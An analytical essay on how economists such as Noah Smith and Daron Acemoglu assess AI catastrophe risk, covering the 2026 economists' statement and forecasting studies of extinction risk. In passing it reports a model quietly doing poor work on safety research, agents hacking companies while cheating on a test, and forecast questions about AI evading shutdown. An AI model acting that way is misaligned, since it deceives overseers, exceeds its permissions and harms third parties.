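Smith makes a better argument in the second debate, that a superintelligence would have very little reason to kill us. A capable system doesn't have to pursue its goal without limit. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a system that is meant to keep a room at 68 degrees and ends up building a mining empire to do it. The page then suggests that many other systems could make a goal much more likely to be met without behaving so much like that. If developers build one of those, Smith may be right, but the reason would be its design rather than its intelligence.

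An AI with no reason to kill us may also have no reason to spare us. People often build over anthills even though they rarely hate ants.

Smith's 0.1% is hard to defend, especially since he says we cannot know what a superintelligence would want. Even someone who is 90% sure it would be peaceful, and who gives extinction a 10% chance if it isn't, arrives at a 1% risk of extinction.

### Obedient agents and hostile people

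The catastrophe in Smith's August scenario comes from misuse rather than misalignment. The AI is "well-aligned", by which he means that it does exactly what its user tells it, but the user wants everyone dead. Better methods for making AI obey its users would not prevent such misuse and could make it easier.

Smith expects AI to pass through three stages, which he calls chatbot, genie and god. A genie has great power but no stable aims of its own, and will serve anyone. He thinks a genie is more dangerous than a god. Jones had told him that the dangers of AI would probably arrive before the largest benefits, and Smith took this to be nearly the same idea. Hanson had doubted that capable AIs would become agents with their own goals, whereas Smith fears agents that faithfully adopt someone else's goals.

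He told Shapira that he had not realised how long agents could keep following orders as they became more powerful and worked for longer without supervision. AI can change how many people are able to attempt such a disaster, which also undermines his 2023 argument that some zealot would eventually bring one about without a chatbot's help. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1% when ten people try and 9.5% when a thousand do. These invented numbers assume that the attempts are independent, but if the biology is too hard, all thousand will fail for the same reason.

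Smith's estimates cover different outcomes, so they are easy to misread:

| When | Outcome | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First debate | Human extinction | 0.1% |
| Same period, as he recalled it later | Collapse of civilisation | Perhaps 1% |
| Second debate | Collapse or extinction because people misuse AI agents | About 10% |
| August 2026 | Collapse because of bioterrorism with AI | About 10% |
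| August 2026 | "World-changing" destruction from the same cause | About 30% |

Shapira announced a tenfold increase, and Smith agreed. That fits the estimates for collapse, but it does not mean that Smith gives extinction a 10% chance, because he expects some people to survive. When Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse from which humanity never recovers, Smith said he did not know enough to give a useful number. He said his earlier view of the risk from superintelligence itself was "still pretty much where I am".

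Smith arrived at the 10% partly by arguing with chatbots. They began at about 1.5%, and he "badgered" them until they reached 10%. Because they raised their estimates under pressure, their final number is poor evidence of the risk. Smith also looked at a 2023 study in which forecasts clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second group were right, which is a reasonable way to choose precautions but doesn't measure the risk.

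Smith does not say what period the 10% covers. Spread over twenty years, it would be about 0.5% a year. If a collapse were as bad as extinction, then under Jones's rule AI would have to add more than three percentage points to annual growth to justify that risk, about six times what Cowen expects.

Smith lowers his estimate when he hears that an agent has disobeyed. He told Shapira that an agent that sometimes ignores orders might refuse to help a terrorist, and that a small incident warns society before a large one. The warning is valuable if the incident is small, but an agent that ignores a terrorist may also ignore the people trying to keep it safe. The OpenAI model that quietly did poor work, apparently because of ethical doubts, was working on safety research.

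Smith thinks the second most likely catastrophe, after deliberate misuse, is that an AI agent misunderstands an instruction and causes a disaster nobody intended. That is a form of misalignment, even though the agent isn't trying to take over.

### What he wants governments to do

Smith told Shapira that a 10% risk was high enough to justify drastic action, but that he did not know whether a pause or some other policy was right. He had stronger opinions about persuasion, arguing that governments act on dangers that resemble something they have already seen. He said the United States began to watch fertiliser sales closely only after Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser in a bombing. He therefore advised campaigners to start with bioterrorism and leave superintelligence for later. He called Yudkowsky's and Shapira's record of getting safety policies adopted "nil", and said that clearer warnings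 about superintelligence would make action less likely.

Events in September 2026 partly contradicted Smith. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Smith (2026) reported in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Coxon was soon on national news, Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence. Politicians could evidently take an unfamiliar danger seriously. However, a swarm of AI agents had recently hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test. Amodei gave that attack as one reason for wanting a slowdown, and Smith listed it among the possible reasons Coxon's warning had spread so widely. If the attack did help spread the warning, it was the kind of smaller incident that Smith thinks people need before they act.

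Smith, who had refused to sign the economists' statement in July, wrote that sceptics and China both still had to become "properly scared". The terrorist in his scenario uses a Chinese model that is some way behind the best ones, so a slowdown agreed only among American companies would not remove it.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubted in November that safety debates should centre on whether AI will soon improve itself very rapidly. In December he and Naam called for better detection of pathogens, faster vaccines and treatments, and cleaner indoor air. They do not think these measures will be enough, because nobody can repair the human body's weaknesses the way a programmer repairs code, so they also want to stop people from creating biological weapons. They argue that governments should prepare for the AI that will exist when these defences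 are ready, not the AI of today. A slowdown would narrow the gap between the two, whether or not a superintelligence would be peaceful.

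## Daron Acemoglu and the 2026 statement by economists

In 2021 Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist, told newspaper readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and in July 2026 he helped revise and then signed the economists' statement that Noah Smith refused to sign. Most of his reasons have stayed the same, although signing these documents looks like a change of mind.

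In the 2021 article, Acemoglu mentioned warnings from people such as Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but answered that we should fear what AI already was, not what it might become. He argued that nearly all progress had been on narrow tasks and that AI had nothing "close to true reasoning". He described how narrow AI could put people out of work or help authoritarian governments. Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Acemoglu had reached his conclusion about superintelligence without discussing superintelligence any further. Harm from today's AI is a good reason to regulate it, but it is no evidence about whether a later system will be dangerous.

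### A forecast of half a percent in ten years

Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. That year he also published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which became the best-known sceptical forecast of AI's economic effects. He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. The gain is roughly the share of tasks that AI takes over multiplied by the average cost saving on each.

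Other researchers had estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work, and a study of computer vision suggested that companies could profitably automate 23% of such tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, AI had cut labour costs by an average of 27%, which is about 15.4% of total costs because labour is only part of them. The gain is then

0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071, or 0.71% over ten years.

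Acemoglu lowered this figure to about 0.55% because the experiments had mostly covered easy tasks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by 1% or 1.5% over the decade as a result. Even Cowen's extra half point of growth a year would add about 5% over the same period, three to five times as much.

Smith has complained that Acemoglu got such a low number by arbitrarily leaving out parts of his own model. The calculation does mostly cover savings on things people already do, although Acemoglu agrees that AI can also raise productivity by making new things possible. He told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and that he doubted it was near. He thinks current models can't judge the mood of a group or connect ideas from distant fields. The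 0.55% figure is therefore a forecast for a decade without AGI, and isn't evidence that AGI won't arrive or that it would be safe.

In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded on 15 July, Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he wanted to revise the estimate. Acemoglu said he would raise it "a little bit, but not radically". He said the models had improved faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary companies need had developed slowly. He acknowledged that AI agents might change this within two or three years. When Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, Acemoglu said he wished it would. He expected one or two years of very fast growth in an otherwise unremarkable decade.

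Like Caplan, Acemoglu has changed his mind much more about what AI can do than about what it will do to the economy. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning they string words together without understanding them. In August, Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that you would need to have your head in the sand to believe this now, and he praised the way AI produces mathematical proofs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

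### Eighty-eight words

Four economists organised "We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy": Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (on leave at Anthropic), and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that tests AI systems. They released it on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). By the end of the week, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

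The signers come from all over the profession. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* names Paul Krugman on the left and Cowen on the right, and The Decoder adds Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke. Alex Tabarrok signed, as did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The whole text is 88 words long, by the count in The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy*. It makes three points:

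1. AI "may become radically more powerful" over the next ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It could bring risks, including large-scale job losses, as well as opportunities such as much higher living standards.
3. Economists, governments and the technology industry "must act now to understand" what such AI would do to the economy. They must also build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that will steer it towards complementing people and benefiting society.

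The first two points describe what "may" or "could" happen, without giving probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of radically more powerful AI can sign as honestly as someone who thinks the chance is 95%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists put the chance of AI surpassing people at most tasks by 2030 at 14% on average. Anyone with that view could accept the first point without changing their mind.

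*Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (DeLong and Smith, 2026) combines Smith's objections with comments by Brad DeLong, an economic historian. DeLong calls the comparison with the Industrial Revolution misleading because the changes between 1775 and 1875 stand out for coming first and were not especially large by the standard of what came later. He says such waves of change have usually taken about thirty years since 1870, though he accepts that this one might take ten.

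Job loss is the only risk mentioned in the statement. It contains nothing about extinction, misalignment or losing control of AI, although a signer could have had those in mind because the wording is "risks, including". The organisers almost certainly did not overlook the subject, since Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek edited the book that includes Jones's paper on existential risk. They wrote a statement about the economy, and the debate that followed was almost entirely about jobs and regulation.

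### The argument about "steer"

Most of the critics accepted that AI might become very powerful. They objected to the third point, especially the verb "steer." David Henderson, a free-market economist, agreed with the first two points but thought "steer" sounded very much like government control. He was somewhat disappointed that Cowen had signed and more disappointed in Tabarrok, whom he considers the more free-market of the two.

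Smith argued in Noahpinion that steering is basically impossible, because inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions. James Watt could not have predicted in 1765 whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that human radiologists would disappear within a few years, but their hiring and pay boomed instead. Smith also asked who would do the steering, a question he thinks Acemoglu and Simon Johnson failed to answer in their book *Power and Progress*. And he didn't want to endorse in advance any policies the organisers might announce later.

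John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution had been arguing with Acemoglu for some time. In an earlier essay, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he used Acemoglu as his example of the thinking he opposes. On a Cato Institute podcast about the statement, Cochrane said that economists have a standard procedure for regulation: identify a market failure, show that a rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might go wrong. He thought the signers had skipped all of these steps. He pointed out that farmers and weavers had lost work to machines and that other jobs had replaced theirs.

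Some of the signers support proposals to make companies get a regulator's approval before they release a model, and these especially worried Cochrane. He expected officials to use that power for censorship and to start by testing what a model tells people about disputed elections or Tiananmen Square. He also thought large AI companies would welcome rules that kept out competitors.

Acemoglu denies wanting such a regulator. He told Cowen that he had never argued for officials to decide which AI is "pro-worker", his term for AI that lets people do new or more sophisticated work. For example, it might let a nurse handle cases that once needed a doctor. He wants entrepreneurs and companies to change their aims, with public policy in a supporting role. According to Lichtenberg, his new book also proposes reconsidering how governments tax capital gains and wages, and limiting the dominance of big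 technology companies.

Acemoglu's evidence that companies have a choice comes from car factories. When Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German carmakers brought in robots, they redesigned jobs and created new tasks for their workers. American carmakers did much less of this. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that nobody can influence how a technology affects workers. But Smith's objection is about choosing what to invent, and those companies were choosing how to use robots that already existed. Acemoglu also hasn't explained why a company would give up a profitable way of replacing workers just because its founders had heard a better argument.

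Korinek gave the signers' best reason for not waiting. Societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, he said in the Stanford release, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for fifteen years, drew a different conclusion from AI's speed. In geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he rewrote the letter's third point to call for the ability to respond quickly to AI's problems rather than to steer AI in advance. A reader replied that institutions might not be able to catch up with a system that moves faster than they can legislate.

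The evidence on jobs is inconclusive. Smith notes that employment rates for young Americans, including recent graduates, are about the same as before ChatGPT. In Brynjolfsson's data, however, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is falling by more than 4% a year. But waiting is a defensible risk, because if the optimists are wrong, a government can still support the people who lost their jobs.

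Cochrane's argument is much harder to defend for existential risk. His example was aviation, where early aircraft were dangerous and people fixed the problems as they arose, which was possible because each crash left plenty of people alive to study it. Cochrane also wanted supporters of regulation to identify a market failure, and that is easier for existential risk than for jobs. A company whose product might kill everyone would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, a standard market failure, and Acemoglu's model with Todd Lensman depends on it. The risk might still be too small to justify regulation, but Cochrane would have to argue that separately. He didn't need to because the signers had mentioned only jobs.

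Other critics thought the statement contained too little to argue about. DeLong distrusts people who first want everyone to agree that something must be done, because they usually have something specific in mind. He also found "act now to understand" self-contradictory, since thinking ought to come before acting. Still, he wasn't sure he would have refused to sign such a thin statement.

Dave Karpf, a political scientist, called the statement a request for research funding. He thought its title and famous names mattered most, because the AI industry needs a steady supply of news about how fast the future is arriving. He cited the *New York Times* headline, in which economists and technology leaders "warn of A.I. threats". Karpf is right that the headline is far stronger than the text, but he offers little evidence for the motive beyond the fact that publicity suits AI companies. Brynjolfsson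 gave the newspaper a simpler explanation, which ThePrint quotes. He feared that economists and policymakers would not be ready for "the tsunami that's coming".

### What a signature shows

The organisers changed the text to win signatures. Acemoglu wrote on X that he could not have signed the first version and that he helped revise it. He said that, most importantly, he wholeheartedly agreed with the ending about steering AI. Smith guesses that Acemoglu supplied the word "steer", though Acemoglu hasn't said which words were his.

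Two days after the statement's release, Cowen and Acemoglu disagreed about most of what it covers. Cowen thinks automation created the link between mass production and shared prosperity, but Acemoglu thinks automation can break that link unless companies also create new tasks for workers. Cowen expects AI's benefits to spread to its users, as those of electricity did, whereas Acemoglu fears that they will be concentrated in a few hands. Cowen also said that he completely rejected the "crazy utopian or dystopian estimates" of AI's effect on productivity, shortly after signing the statement that AI could outdo the Industrial Revolution. These views are compatible because the statement claims only that such an effect is possible.

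A signature is evidence of a belief only if people who hold that belief are more likely to sign than people who don't. Suppose that 20% of economists think extinction is a serious risk, and that 60% of them would sign a given statement, as would 50% of other economists. About 23% of the signers would then be worried about extinction, hardly more than in the profession as a whole. If the statement were explicitly about extinction, and only 5% of the others would sign it, the worried share would be 75%. The numbers are invented, but "We Must Act Now" is clearly much closer to the first case.

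Whether an economist signed the statement is a poor guide to their view of catastrophe. Smith refused to sign, yet he puts the chance that AI will cause civilisation to collapse at about 10%, and he called AI "a very severe security threat" in the post explaining his refusal. Cowen, who signed, still considers catastrophe unlikely.

The signatures do show a change in what economists will say in public about the economy. Acemoglu and Johnson had long played down predictions of mass job losses. Acemoglu still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters expect, but according to The Next Web, recent advances have made him more worried. He thinks AI will severely harm people's livelihoods if it does to office work what robots did to factory work, only faster.

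### Statements about losing control

Economists had other chances to sign a stronger statement. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, warns of engineered pandemics and of growing difficulty in keeping "meaningful human control" over AI. Its signers asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Transformer pointed out in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* that the signers did not specify the limits, and thought American opposition made concrete results unlikely.

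A month later the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. Davies (2025) reported that more than 850 public figures had signed. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The call for a prohibition doesn't mention extinction, but the institute's announcement does, in a list of concerns that begins with people losing their economic role (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*).

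The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a January meeting in New Orleans. Its supporters, who include the conservative Steve Bannon, trade unions and religious groups, announced it in March. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles under five themes, the first of which is keeping humans in charge. According to AI Productivity's *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies*, the demands include a ban on superintelligence until experts agree it is safe, and mandatory shutdown mechanisms for advanced systems.

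| Statement | Gravest danger it raises | Main demand | Economists among the signers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Engineered pandemics, loss of human control | International limits on AI by the end of 2026 | Acemoglu, Oliver Hart, Stiglitz, Yanis Varoufakis |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Extinction, in the announcement | A conditional ban on superintelligence | Acemoglu |
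| Pro-Human declaration, March 2026 | Loss of human control | A conditional ban and ways to shut AI down | Unclear |
| We Must Act Now, July 2026 | Large-scale job losses | Research and institutions to steer AI | Acemoglu, Bernanke, Cowen, Krugman, Stiglitz, Tabarrok and many others |

Hart and Stiglitz are Nobel laureates, and Varoufakis is a former Greek finance minister. Their signatures on the red lines call are better evidence of concern about catastrophe than any signature on the July statement. But the call also covers disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights, so a person can support it without fearing extinction. Gary Marcus, for example, signed it and a year later told television viewers not to worry that AI would kill everyone.

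The superintelligence statement is harder to sign for an unrelated reason, which is that following it would stop companies from building something they are openly trying to build. Acemoglu is the only economist the institute named in its announcement.

### What Acemoglu fears

When Acemoglu discusses catastrophe, he usually means a political one. In April 2026 he told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that almost everyone underestimates the dangers Donald Trump poses. The dangers he listed in the article, *AI is bad for equality, the working class, and democracy*, include the death of American democracy, international wars and "the loss of control over artificial intelligence". He didn't explain whether he meant an AI that escapes its makers or an industry that no government restrains. His other comments on AI to Calcalist were about an investment bubble, inequality and the loss of meaningful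 jobs, so he more likely meant the second.

In June he called for global governance of AI, including safety rules and cooperation with China, to keep the race between the two countries from getting out of control. In August he said he was "very worried that things won't work out if we don't change things now". He most wanted to avoid a future in which 50% to 70% of people have no job and feel dispensable, because he didn't think liberal democracy could survive it.

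His worst case has also been quite different from Yudkowsky's. *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, a late 2024 essay in Project Syndicate, describes the "worst of all possible worlds" as one in which AI displaces workers and spreads misinformation but delivers none of its transformative benefits. In that future AI does harm without becoming very capable, whereas the usual argument for extinction starts from AI that is too capable to control.

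This helps to explain why Acemoglu, who had told people to stop worrying about superintelligence, later signed a call to ban it. He thinks the pursuit of AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and he told Cowen that trying to reach it through large language models was using up everyone's energy and resources. Someone with those views would want companies to stop even if superintelligence were safe. Still, the ban he called for would remain until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be controlled, so he presumably accepts that control is a real problem, which he didn't concede in 2021.

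It remains unclear how large Acemoglu thinks the problem is. His model with Lensman relies on other people's estimates of the risk. He told Cowen there was about a 30% chance that the companies building the leading models would not capture most of the profits, but said he was "just making it up". He doesn't appear to have offered even that kind of guess about extinction.

Acemoglu's definition of good AI doesn't address the danger either. A very capable system could make nurses and electricians better at their jobs while pursuing aims its makers had not intended. It would meet his description of pro-worker AI for as long as it kept helping them, but Yudkowsky expects this kind of system to turn on people once it is strong enough.

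## A structured debate that looked for the source of the disagreement

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the survey of economists on growth, has asked people to estimate the risk of extinction from AI and paid some of them to work out why their estimates differ so much.

The participants were mainly AI safety researchers, specialists in other large-scale risks, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually about politics over a year or two). Most were not economists, but the results are still relevant to economists' views because the sceptics gave many of the same reasons as the economists: new technology spreads slowly, extinction takes many separate steps, and some important tasks will still need people. One of the lead researchers, Ezra Karger, is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

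### The 2022 tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that would not necessarily kill everyone, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do over the next few years, so differing expectations about near-term progress could not explain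 much of the gap in their estimates of risk.

Critics had simpler explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no other participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next study partly to test these explanations.

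### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 it brought 22 people together for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly look for evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10%.

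The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median worried participant.

The participants were forecasting the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which was defined strictly. Humanity had to go extinct or collapse so badly that for a million years its population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI that took permanent control of a large and comfortable human population would not count. One worried participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, partly because such a takeover had come to seem more plausible.

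| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. One of them halved an estimate of 60% largely for that reason.

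Misunderstanding does not explain the result well either. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written for itself. But the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already taken part in one tournament without being persuaded. People who were easier to persuade might have changed their views more.

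### How to score a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question C, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely an existential catastrophe (U) would be after a "yes". These two numbers and a person's overall estimate P(U) determine how worried that person should be after a "no":

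P(U | no) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | yes)] / [1 − P(C)].

A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. If AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave these disasters only about a 0.25% chance of happening, so they did not expect to learn much from the question.

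The researchers tested whether a question would bring two people's risk estimates closer by comparing the current gap between them with the gap the two should expect once the answer is known. In one pair, a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake put the risk at 0.20% and a worried participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The question for this pair was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut it down.

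| | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two chances of a "yes" into one of 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

about one point less than before. The study's official score measures the gap on a logarithmic scale, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often a bigger change of mind than going from 15% to 18%. On that scale the gap shrinks by 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues give the expected gap as 21.48 points, which seems to come from taking 5.35% off the original 22.7.)

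If the answer turned out to be "yes", Blake and Yael would end up further apart. They expect their views to move closer together only because they think "no" is more likely, and a "no" would make Yael a little less worried.

### What would narrow the gap

This was also the best question for the study as a whole. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. That count includes a quick version of the same question, which scored 5.69%. The table lists it with some of the other questions and gives the expected effect of each on the median pair. All the questions have a 2030 deadline except the one about world output.

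| Question | Worried: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Effect on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers find AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Narrows by 5.35% |
| AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car | 20% | 5% | Narrows by 2.81% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | Narrows by 2.11% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | Narrows by 0.09% |
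| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Widens by 1.64% |
| World output rises 15% above its previous peak in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | Widens by 5.34% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | Widens by 10.33% |

Arithmetic partly explains why the best score was only about 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. Sceptics this confident must expect most news to leave their estimates roughly unchanged. The researchers also asked about each question separately, so nobody knows how far several surprises in a row would move people.

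The growth results matter most for the economists. The median person on each side would not change their estimate of extinction risk after learning whether the US economy grows by 4% a year. Whether the world economy would grow by 15% in a year was the most informative question for the worried group, but people disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, since they were getting useful work out of it. Others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Caplan and Moll have bet on similar questions, but even a clear win for either side would do little to settle this argument.

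Each group would learn a lot if people like themselves changed their minds. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Both sides presumably assumed that people they trusted would have good reasons for changing their minds.

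These scores are rough. When the researchers resampled their 22 participants, much of the ranking of the sceptics' questions appeared to be due to chance. Conditional forecasts can also change when people think for longer. After ten minutes, the median worried participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused the two growing disasters. When the group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, its median was 17%, lower than its estimate without any disasters. Several participants presumably came to think that a visible disaster would frighten governments into acting.

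### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI, though, and the superforecasters by more. The institute gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models achieved in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

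| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts had also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. This is a reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because by 2023 both sides of the smaller study already gave about a 90% chance that, before 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work.

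At least one of the proposed cruxes now has an answer. The list of famous mathematical problems included the Millennium Prize problems that were still unsolved in 2023, and AI has since solved two of them, although the study leaves the formal ruling to a panel. In September, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptics had given such a result twice the probability that the worried participants had. It was always a poor crux, because neither group expected a "yes" to change its estimate much. After a "yes", the median worried participant expected to put the risk at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%, almost exactly where both groups finished in 2023.

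The question about replication and shutdown stays open until the end of 2030. Another of the sceptics' more informative questions was whether a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power. The behaviour that qualifies in the study includes a system hacking on its own initiative, and the agents that broke into several companies in 2026 while cheating on a test seem to fit that description. But the answer is "yes" only if the developer also tried to disable or destroy the system itself, and stopping one attack would probably not count.

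The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more.

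The two groups also nearly agree about whether and when AGI will arrive. The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

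Superforecasters have moved towards the experts on how much AI will matter, but these results don't show whether they have also moved on how likely it is to kill everyone. The June report does not include a forecast of extinction. About 70% of superforecasters expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

### Empiricists and extrapolators

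In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond suggested another way to divide the two sides. He argues that people keep underestimating AI because of "exponential blindness," meaning that they look at what it can do now and fail to see where the trend leads. His example is METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can reliably complete, based on how long they would take a person. That length has been doubling every five to seven months. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve was about to flatten, and on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the trend.

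Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares that forecast to the *World Energy Outlook*, which predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off. Exponential growth eventually slows down, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict when.

The 2026 survey fits badly with the idea that Hammond's division explains the dispute about extinction. If it did, the people who extrapolate should be the people who worry. In May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person about three hours. If that task length doubles every six months, it will pass eight hours around January 2027. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028 and the median expert not until 2030. Both groups therefore expected the trend to slow, and the experts expected it to slow more.

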